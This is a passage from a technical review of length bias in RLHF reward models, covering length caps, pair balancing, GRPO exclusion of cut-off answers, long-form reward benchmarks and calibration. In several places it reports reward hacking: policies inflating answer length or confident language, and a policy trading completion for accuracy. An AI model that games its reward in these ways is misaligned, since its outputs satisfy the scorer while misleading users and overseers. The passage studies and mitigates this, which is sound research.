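One of the overcorrected models was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Its rewards still had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the answers in that benchmark. This correlation pools answers to different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may also tend to get good ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the five models' correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

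A policy may still write long answers when the correlation is weak. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used the same Skywork reward model to train two Qwen3 policies with GRPO on prompts from a chatbot arena. They also tested a version that multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the others in its group. The table gives scores and average lengths on two chat benchmarks.

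| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward scaled by length | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward scaled by length | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

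Ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers, which is odd because the reward model penalizes wordy mathematics answers. The most likely explanation is that the reward model's preferences differ between mathematics and open-ended chat. Training may also have amplified, over many steps, a slight preference for longer answers.

Answers can also get longer without any learned reward. When Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model with a rule that only checked whether its final result was correct, its average answer on the MATH500 benchmark grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Growth in length alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is biased.

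### How much of the preference is legitimate

People often want detail, so a reward model should give some credit for it. Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into its information content, which tends to increase with length, and its "desirability", which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. GPT-4 as judge rewarded added information, but it also marked answers down for broad, unrelated details, even when the amount of information was roughly constant.

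People and language models can differ on how much detail is enough. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was to judge whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an essay of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter answer. Labels from language models may therefore have more length bias than labels from people.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some visitors may vote based on length or formatting without reading both answers carefully, and that such effects are hard to separate from what users really want. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse results on safety-critical criteria.

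Little of the growth in length seems to have been useful in Li and colleagues' experiments. Their length-scaled policies matched or beat the ordinary ones on both benchmarks with far fewer tokens, so the extra thousand tokens did little or nothing to raise the judges' scores. Other tasks, such as contract review, may need the extra length.

Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to be sensitive to length, as long as wordiness alone doesn't make it prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. This is easy to check in mathematics and much harder to check for an essay.

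### What a length cap does to the length slope

A length cap changes the learned preference for length if the longer answer wins at different rates in the pairs it removes and the pairs it keeps. In each of the three invented datasets below, the cap removes half of the pairs, regardless of which answer won. The "lead" is the reward advantage that a model would give the longer answer if its only input were which answer was longer.

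| Dataset | Longer answer wins, pairs under the cap | Longer answer wins, pairs over the cap | Lead before filtering | Lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is the same at all lengths | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Annotators skim long pairs and pick the answer that looks thorough | 55% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| The longest answers are padded, and annotators notice | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.41 |

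If the preference for longer answers is the same at all lengths, the cap does not change length bias. Singhal and colleagues' data shows that this is a realistic possibility. Their reward models strongly favored longer answers even though the training answers were short, averaging between 45 and 236 tokens. A cap of 1,024 tokens would have removed few of them.

If annotators skim, the cap reduces length bias because it removes the pairs in which length influenced the label most. But if the overlong pairs came from tasks where people need the extra detail, the cap would lower the length slope by the same amount while moving the reward away from what people want. To tell the two situations apart, a team could pay careful readers to rejudge a sample of the overlong pairs. If they also preferred the longer answer 70% of the time, the preference would be legitimate.

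When answers are padded, the cap makes the bias worse because it removes the pairs that show extra length can hurt, as in the earlier example of a reward that rises with length and then falls.

A large reward model represents more than which answer is longer, so it could learn one preference for pairs of short answers and another for pairs of long ones. The cap would then barely change the preference for short pairs but would remove the evidence about long ones.

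Filters that don't use length can change the preference for longer answers far more than a length cap would. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) examined 155,577 pairs from Arena, the chatbot comparison site. The shorter answer had won in 40.3% of them. They used three existing methods to estimate how much each pair would help a reward model judge science, mathematics and coding answers, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. The table gives the share of kept pairs that the shorter answer had won.

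| Selection method | 10% of pairs kept | 90% of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% |

In a random 10% of the data, the shorter answer had won 39.9% of the pairs, almost the same as in the full data. TracIn kept 20% of the pairs that the shorter answer had won and about 3% of the rest. All three methods score a pair by the gradient of its training loss. That gradient depends on the label, so the selection can too, even though none of the methods explicitly uses length. In the retention formula, TracIn's selection adds about 1.8 in favor of the shorter answer, enough to turn a clear preference for long answers into a stronger preference for short ones.

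Driss and colleagues analyzed the selected data but not the length preferences of the reward models trained on it. Those models had much higher test losses when only 10% of the pairs remained, but the researchers do not claim that the skew in length was the cause. When 90% of the pairs remained, the skew almost disappeared, which suggests that a mild filter of this kind is unlikely to change the average preference for length much.

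### Balancing the length difference within pairs

A cap filters by the total length of each text, regardless of the label. Developers who want to reduce length bias can instead balance the data, using the difference in length between the two answers and which one was preferred. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

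Suppose the longer answer wins 300 of the 500 pairs with a given length difference. Balancing keeps 200 of those wins and all 200 losses. The retention probability is 2/3 for wins and 1 for losses, so the added term is log(2/3) ≈ −0.41, which cancels the longer answer's average advantage. In general, if the longer answer wins a share q of the pairs, the added term is log[(1 − q)/q].

Balancing deliberately selects pairs based on their labels, and it reduces the reward for length whether or not the length was useful. In the example, a longer answer that should win 80% of the time wins 73% of the time in the balanced data, and one that is exactly as good as the shorter answer wins 40% of the time. If the average lead grows in proportion to the length difference, a reward model trained on the balanced pairs learns the original reward minus a fixed amount per token.

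Balancing a mixed dataset can also create new biases. Suppose the 500 pairs come equally from coding, where the longer answer wins 70% of the time, and from quick questions, where it wins half the time. After balancing, the longer answer wins 61% of the coding pairs and 40% of the quick ones. The reward model could still favor length in coding and would now penalize it in quick questions, where length made no difference before. Balancing each task separately would avoid this, but it would also remove any legitimate preference for detail in coding.

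Unlike a cap, balancing keeps long texts in the data. It keeps a pair of 3,000-token answers because they don't differ in length, while a strict cap of 1,024 tokens removes them. But balancing discards some pairs in which the longer answer won. With the win rates in Singhal and colleagues' datasets, it removes at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD, leaving aside pairs of equal length.

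| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Test accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Test accuracy, balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation on two of the three datasets but lowered accuracy on all three, partly because the test pairs still favored longer answers and the balanced models could no longer use length as a clue. The balanced WebGPT model was less accurate than always picking the longer answer, which would be right 55.7% of the time, so it had learned very little else. On Stack, the balanced model beat that rule without any preference for length.

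The correlation on RLCD barely changed, possibly because length is associated with other features that predict the winner there, such as whether a reply engages with the question at all. Balancing the totals doesn't remove those associations.

The policies trained on balanced rewards also gave mixed results. On Stack, the average answer shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and 57% of the time the simulated annotators preferred these answers to those of the ordinary policy. On RLCD, answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82, and the annotators preferred them only 44% of the time. Instead of balancing, Singhal and colleagues also tried training on the roughly half of pairs in which an earlier reward model had little confidence. This lowered accuracy on every dataset and substantially reduced the correlation between length and reward only on Stack, to 0.31.

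Reducing length bias can have side effects even when it succeeds. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Training without the penalty did not increase confidence or errors. Their explanation is that once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training increased confident language, which the reward model also scored highly. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule out such a shift, because it appears only in the answers that the new policy writes. Balancing changes the reward in much the same way as a penalty, so it carries a similar risk.

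### How policies outgrow the training data

A length cap and length bias can reinforce each other during policy training. The reward model is trained on pairs of short answers and learns to prefer the longer one. The policy then writes longer answers until many of them exceed the cap, and the reward model has to score answers longer than any it was trained on.

The formula given earlier for the best policy under the training objective shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the starting lengths follow a normal distribution, the reward rises with length at a constant slope, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to length. The average length then grows by

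slope × variance of length / β.

If answers initially average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, the slope is 0.5 per thousand tokens, and β is 0.05 (the value Shen and colleagues used), the average grows by 0.5 × 0.3² / 0.05 = 0.9 thousand tokens, to 1,500. The share of answers over 1,024 tokens rises from 8% to 94%. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum. The calculation also assumes that the learned slope continues beyond the cap, where no training data confirms it.

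Many teams collect new comparisons from the latest policy, which would normally correct the error because annotators would mark down answers that had become too long. But if a team applies the same cap to the new pairs, it drops most of that evidence. With the lengths in the example, and assuming the two lengths in a pair are independent, the cap removes 15% of the pairs from the starting policy and 99.7% of those from the trained policy, leaving only pairs of the trained policy's shortest answers.

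In Li and colleagues' run, the Arena-Hard answers averaged 1,171 tokens before training, which is already outside the range of a reward model trained under Hugging Face's default cap of 1,024. Their Skywork reward model had a limit of 16,000 tokens, well above even the average of 2,343. Raising the cap removes the mismatch with the training data, but a policy can still exploit a preference for length that the reward model learned within its range.

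A generation cap limits how long answers can grow. Singhal and colleagues found that their Stack policy tended to write answers of unbounded length after training, even with a higher cap than the original software used. The cap cuts these answers off but does not train the policy to write shorter ones.

### Excluding answers that reach the limit

The closest experiments on excluding long answers from training come from reinforcement learning for reasoning models. An answer cut off at the generation cap has no final result, so a rule that checks the result scores it as wrong. Developers can train on that score or exclude the answer from the update.

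GRPO allows two kinds of exclusion because it compares each answer with its group's average. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem, of which one is correct, one is finished but wrong, and two reach the cap. The table shows how strongly GRPO raises or lowers each answer's probability.

| Answer | Reward | No exclusion | Excluded from the group average and the update | Excluded from the update only |
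|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Finished but wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Cut off | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The case for excluding cut-off answers is that they may contain sound reasoning, and punishing them could teach the policy that the reasoning was bad. In *DAPO*, adding exclusion to ordinary GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 36. *DAPO* then added other techniques one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether exclusion still helps once those are in place.

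In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of exclusion on a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. In their main mathematics run under that cap, about 40% of answers were cut off at first. They point out that the average reward for a prompt is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. A policy trained without exclusion can increase its reward by raising either one, but with full exclusion it gains nothing from finishing more often.

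The experiment confirmed this. When He and colleagues excluded cut-off answers from both the group average and the update, finished answers became more accurate, but more answers were cut off and overall accuracy fell. For example, if 60% of answers finish and 50% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 30%. If only 40% finish and 60% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 24%. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. Excluding cut-off answers only from the update had an intermediate effect.

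Exclusion did not help with a larger budget either. When the researchers tested the models with room for about 32,000 tokens, enough for most answers to finish, all the strategies scored the same on the AIME. The main run counted cut-off answers as wrong. Under the larger budget, its average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. When the researchers later raised the training cap, answers grew again and accuracy improved, so punishing unfinished answers had not damaged the model's ability to use long reasoning.

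*VL Norm* (2025) reports a similar result on an arithmetic puzzle. Of the methods compared, DAPO produced the longest answers with exclusion and the shortest with its gradual penalty for approaching the length cap. Neither variant improved performance, and the short answers appeared to limit the policy's exploration.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues against excluding overlong rollouts because exclusion puts no pressure on the policy to finish, and users still receive the long answers that were left out of training. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so exclusion also removes more of the training signal from hard problems than from easy ones, much as a length cap removes more preference pairs from some tasks than from others. Most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without exclusion because it overlapped with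 the length penalty, according to documentation for the verl library that kalomaze quotes. Kalomaze objects that the two do different things, since only the penalty makes a long answer score lower than a short one.

As an example, kalomaze cites Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, whose developers considered exclusion essential for stable training. In their runs, rewards rose while test scores fell. Larger batches reduced the problem, and kalomaze concedes that too many other factors were involved to blame exclusion for it.

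The reasoning experiments are only partly comparable to filtering preference data. Under a correctness rule, every cut-off answer counts as a failure, so excluding these answers removes only evidence against long answers. A length cap on preference pairs removes the long answers' wins as well as their losses. The experiments are therefore most relevant to datasets in which the longest answers usually lose, because there, too, the filter mainly removes evidence that an answer can be too long.

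Singhal and colleagues excluded long answers while training a policy on a learned reward, replacing any answer above a length threshold with another from the same batch. On WebGPT, the average answer was 127 tokens instead of 230, and simulated annotators rated the policy about as highly as one trained without this exclusion. On Stack and RLCD, the reward did not rise. Exclusion shortened the WebGPT answers because the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores, so most of the updates that exclusion removed would have made answers longer.

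## Scoring answers longer than those in training

A reward model trained under a length cap still scores answers longer than the cap, but those scores can mislead in three ways. The model may score the worse of two long answers higher. It may score the better one higher, but by a gap that implies a much stronger or weaker preference than people have. It may also give long answers as a group too much or too little reward compared with short ones. Most published tests check only the rankings.

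### How good rankings can hide the other failures

Suppose a team tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs of short answers and 1,000 pairs of long ones, with these invented results.

| Pairs | Reward gap | Implied probability that the higher-scoring answer wins | How often people prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 500 short | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 500 long | 2.2 | 90% | 70% |
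| 500 long | 3.9 | 98% | 80% |

The model picks the preferred answer in 75% of both the short and the long pairs, so its accuracy does not reveal a problem. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is the average difference between implied and observed rates across groups of pairs with similar implied probabilities. It is 0 for the short pairs and 19 percentage points for the long ones. The inflated gaps would also affect a policy. With β at 0.5, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the starting odds of the better answer by 5.5, while a gap of 2.2 multiplies them by 81.

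If a reward model scores all long answers too high or too low by the same amount, its accuracy and calibration can still look perfect on pairs of long answers. Suppose a short answer deserves a reward of 1, and two long answers to the same prompt deserve 1.2 and 0.4. If the model adds 2 to every long answer, the long ones score 3.2 and 2.4. The gap between them is still 0.8, but the model now gives the weaker one an 80% chance of beating the short answer, when the true chance is 35%. GRPO would cancel this error in a group of equally long answers, because it subtracts the group's mean. In a group of mixed lengths, the extra 2 would push the policy toward longer answers.

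Drift also affects software that accepts or rejects answers at a fixed score threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting scores into probabilities for such uses, since a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning. If a team fitted that conversion on short answers, any drift would make it wrong for long ones.

### Long-form RewardBench

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on rankings. In *Long-form RewardBench*, they built a test for reward models from answers of at least 200 tokens. They took prompts from existing datasets, favoring those that call for long answers, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard unclear ones. More than 15 language models then wrote the answers.

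| Subset | Source of prompts | Average chosen answer (tokens) | Average rejected answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Quora questions | 1,463 | 1,013 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | RAGBench | 995 | 640 |
| Chat | WildChat | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing | LongWriter | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Mathematical reasoning | DeltaBench | 6,182 | 5,878 |

For mathematics, the researchers used a rule to check whether each solution was correct. In the other subsets, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. The researchers drew one answer at random and matched it with three that had lower scores. They kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the first answer clearly better than each of the others. A reward model passes if it puts the chosen answer above all three rejected ones, which would happen by chance 25% of the time. The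 mathematics subset uses pairs instead, so the chance rate is 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models. The table shows some of their results in percent, alongside each model's score on RewardBench 2, a general test that also mostly uses groups of four.

| Reward model | Type | Long-form RewardBench | Its mathematics subset | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
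| GPT-4.1 | Generative judge | 74.6 | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 74.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 74.4 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative judge | 73.6 | 90.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | Generative judge | 60.9 | 73.1 | 64.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long answers than on general text. The comparison with RewardBench 2 supports this only weakly. Of the 22 models they list, 14 scored lower on the long-form test, but the average difference across all 22 was 1.5 percentage points. The two tests also contain different tasks. Many of the same models scored around 90% on the original RewardBench, but that test uses pairs of answers, which are easier than groups of four.

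The labels are another reason for caution. Most of them are based on GPT-4o's scores, yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick the best of four answers directly, it agreed with the labels only 47 to 60% of the time. A different labeling procedure might have produced different winners. The chosen answers are also longer on average in every subset, so a length bias could raise a reward model's score. Huang and colleagues reply that longer answers often contain more useful information in these tasks, which is plausible but doesn't show whether a reward model is favoring useful information or length.

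Generative judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately instead of choosing among four. GPT-4o's overall result fell from 60.9% to 41.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 73.6% to 40.8%. They often gave several answers the same score, which counts as an error. A team that uses a judge to score a policy's answers one at a time would have the same problem.

### Errors planted in long answers

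In ordinary test pairs, length varies together with topic, style and quality. To separate length from the others, Huang and colleagues took 100 prompts from outside the mathematics subset and had Gemini 2.5 write eight answers to each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in another. With one insertion per 1,000 tokens, this produced 7,200 pairs.

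This test covered only two reward models. GPT-4o, the generative judge, found most errors in answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as the answers got longer. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end, a pattern already seen in language models that search long documents.

The classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was much less sensitive to length, but its performance depended strongly on where the error was and was best when the error came late. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give more weight to the later part of its input because it is trained on texts that share a prompt and differ only after it. Reading the score at the last token may also contribute.

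A policy trained on such a classifier would get a weak signal about mistakes early in a long answer, even if the classifier's average accuracy were the same at every length. Early mistakes can be more serious than later ones, for example when a wrong figure in the second paragraph of a tax calculation carries through to the result.

The two texts in each pair have nearly the same length, so this test measures ranking with little interference from length. It can't detect an overall drift in scores as answers get longer, because that would change both scores by about the same amount.

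### Training on short pairs and testing on long ones

Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a length cap. They built 30,000 preference pairs using the same procedure as for Long-form RewardBench, with prompts that a language model had written to fit existing texts. They divided the pairs into four groups by answer length, trained classifiers and generative judges on the groups, and tested all of them on the benchmark.

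The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed with the length of their training answers. The generative judges did better when they were trained on longer text, and much better with Qwen as the underlying language model than with Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers can handle longer texts without being trained specifically on them.

This is the best reason to worry less about length caps. Unlike the straight line in the earlier example, a classifier built on a language model has already learned something about long texts, and in this experiment that seems to have been enough to keep its rankings stable. Generative judges are more of a concern because they read several answers at once. A judge comparing four answers of 3,000 tokens each has to process at least 12,000 tokens, so it exceeds the lengths in its training data much sooner than a classifier that reads the answers one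 by one.

But the experiment measures only accuracy, so it could have missed changes in the classifiers' confidence with the length of the training answers. Such changes would matter for a policy that learns from the size of the reward gaps.

The result also may not extend to human preferences, because language models labeled both the training pairs and most of the test pairs by the same method. A classifier may have learned GPT-4o's criteria from short answers and succeeded on long ones because GPT-4o applies similar criteria at every length. If people value thoroughness in a short answer but lose patience with it at 4,000 tokens, a classifier trained on their comparisons of short answers could fail on long ones.

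It is also unclear how far the classifiers had to extrapolate. Huang and colleagues plot the results without giving the groups' boundaries in the text, and their benchmark excludes answers under 200 tokens. The test answers average about 3,000 tokens, while some current policies can write more than 20,000. Huang and colleagues also grouped pairs by length regardless of label, so the experiment does not test filters that remove wins and losses at different rates.

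### Short answers to long documents

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report far worse results, but mainly for long contexts rather than long answers. In their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, a reward model compares answers to a question about material of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers ranked the answers with automatic measures suited to each task, such as overlap with a reference summary. To produce many of the weaker answers, they removed evidence from the material or added distracting text before a language model answered.

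Four generative judges first compared answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most of the judges did well, and one was almost always right on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, and none stayed consistently above it at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B got none of the reasoning comparisons right at 128,000 tokens.

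A judge that picked winners at random would be right about half the time, so scores far below 50% point to a problem other than poor understanding. Tang and colleagues found that the judges often failed to give a verdict in the required format. Others ignored the context or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation.

The results on the full benchmark are less uniform. Qwen2.5-72B was right in 57 to 81% of pairs at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier and so unable to produce a badly formatted verdict, was right in 59 to 83% of pairs, depending on the task, without any of the researchers' long-context training. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that classifiers handle length better.

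Tang and colleagues extended the context window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge designed for up to 32,000 tokens, to 128,000. They used either YaRN, which rescales the model's encoding of token positions without further training, or fine-tuning on long examples. Both methods improved the judge somewhat on long contexts but made it significantly worse on the short texts in RewardBench. At 128,000 tokens, the extended judges also showed a strong bias related to length.

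As a remedy, the researchers build long training examples from short ones. They find the passages that matter for a judgment, put only those into a short context, and have a strong language model judge the answers. Then they add the other passages back until the context reaches the desired length, and keep the judgment as the label. This way, the labels don't depend on any model judging 128,000 tokens reliably. In a second stage, several strong models score each answer separately, and the judge being trained learns to prefer explanations that match the majority's verdict. Both stages include ordinary short preference data so that the judge keeps its existing skill.

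The table shows Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy on pairs before and after this training, in percent.

| Context length (tokens) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 8,000 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| 16,000 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| 32,000 | 16.8 | 48.2 |
| 64,000 | 19.0 | 52.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.8 | 73.9 |

Con-J's RewardBench score barely changed, from 84.4% before the training to 84.3% after. Another judge, Qwen3-8B, lost 3.4 points. Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, the training raised Con-J from far below chance to roughly chance, so a large part of the gain may come from learning to give a valid verdict. Con-J ended up well above chance only at 128,000 tokens.

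The same data helped classifiers much less, raising the overall scores of two by 2.9 and 2.3 points. The Skywork model became less accurate on four of the seven pairwise tasks. Tang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the classifiers' high starting accuracy and the modest amount of long training data. The length of training examples may also matter less for classifiers, which would be consistent with Huang and colleagues' experiment.

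*S2L-RM* instead avoids long inputs. A fact-checking step first selects answers that stay close to a reference answer. An ordinary short-context reward model then scores them with only a short query as input.

These results matter for length caps because the prompt counts toward the cap. If a dataset has lost its long conversations and documents, a reward model can't learn from it how to check an answer against them. Adding irrelevant passages to a document doesn't change which answer is better, but this remedy doesn't carry over directly to long answers. Irrelevant passages make an answer worse, so the original preference label may no longer be correct.

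### Confidence on unfamiliar answers

A non-exhaustive search found no study that reports calibration by answer length. Some papers use "calibration" in other senses, which can mislead anyone looking for such a study. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses it to mean removing length bias from scores. *InfAlign* (2024) uses it to mean matching an answer's score to its rank among other answers to the same prompt.

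The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of unfamiliar text. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a DeBERTa classifier on OpenAI's English summarization comparisons, and on versions with the prompts, the answers or both translated into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
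|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers hurt performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed only some of the words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the classifier overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. If a 4,000-token answer resembles the mildly altered texts, a reward model trained on short answers would be overconfident about it. This is only an analogy, since a long answer can be fluent and ordinary apart from its length.

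Stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable calibration. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that more accurate reward models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be better calibrated, though the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact requirements, perhaps because one small error there can make a whole answer wrong. Many long answers are worked solutions, where this can also happen. The correlation was also measured across different models on the same test, so it is weak evidence of how one model's calibration changes with answer length. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment, translating the prompts lowered accuracy but improved calibration.

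Calibration varies widely even on ordinary test answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% for three models with 32 billion parameters. In *RewardUQ* (2026), reward models built on two smaller Qwen3 models had calibration errors below 10%, and the smaller of these reward models were slightly overconfident when they clearly favored one answer.

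Some of this error may come from the labels. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training turns 51% and 99% preferences into the same label. This loss is serious if a dataset records only the majority's verdict on each pair, but not if it records every vote. Because of such errors, a poor result on long answers means little without the same model's result on short ones.

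DPO may also become overconfident on longer answers because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose each token's contribution to the reward gap between two answers varies independently around zero. Answers four times as long would then have gaps twice as large on average. A typical gap of 0.8 would become 1.6, and the implied probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred would rise from 69% to 83%, even if people found it no easier to choose between the longer answers. Real contributions are not independent, so the gap could grow faster or slower than this.

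### Drift in the level of scores

Direct evidence on drift covers only short answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, then fitted a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. The curve pools answers to different prompts, so part of its shape may reflect which prompts get long answers.

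Differences in level can cause wrong rankings when the answers in a pair differ in length. One of Zhao and colleagues' ordinary reward models, based on Gemma2-9B, ranked 80.9% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one. When the preferred answer was shorter, it ranked only 47.6% correctly, slightly worse than chance.

Their plots stop at about 300 tokens. The reward rises over the first 100 tokens but stops rising within the next 200, so a developer who had seen only the first 100 would have wrongly expected it to keep rising. The full curve is no better a basis for predicting the reward at 4,000 tokens.

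## How to detect selection by length

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. If they set those pairs aside after filtering, the test set has the same gaps as the training set. Under a strict length cap, for example, the test set contains no overlong pairs, so the accuracy doesn't reflect any errors the model would make on them.

If the selection is label-dependent, a biased reward model even scores higher than an unbiased one on a test set filtered the same way. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, the long answer wins only a third of the comparisons that remain after filtering. A reward model that penalizes length therefore picks the recorded winner 67% of the time on the filtered test set, while one that ignores length picks it 50% of the time. On unfiltered pairs, both would score 50%.

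In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot arm had to reach for a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun. That policy succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. In some of their experiments, changes that raised accuracy on held-out pairs made the policy worse.

### Overlap between features

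Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyze such failures with methods that statisticians use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. A prompt with two answers corresponds to the treatment, and the label to the outcome. The goal is to predict people's choices between texts that nobody has compared yet.

The prediction is reliable if the data meets three conditions. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to that pair (consistency). The choice of which pairs people judge must be unrelated to which responses they would prefer (unconfoundedness). Every possible pair must have some chance of appearing in the data (positivity).

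No dataset could contain every text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the last condition. They assume that the reward depends on a limited set of features, such as correctness, tone and length. The data then needs to cover only the combinations of those features, a condition they call latent positivity or overlap. Some combinations are naturally rare, such as answers that are both complete and concise.

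Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't analyze length filters, but a strict cap clearly breaks the overlap condition. Skipped comparisons can break unconfoundedness. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more detailed answers. The annotators who skip long comparisons about tax law pose a similar problem because their expertise affects both which comparisons they finish and what they prefer.

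To measure the effect of weak overlap, they used UltraFeedback, where each answer has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on 15,000 pairs without giving the models either score. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The last row of the table shows the results of their formula for normally distributed scores, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

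| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Estimated share of training pairs with a conflict | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

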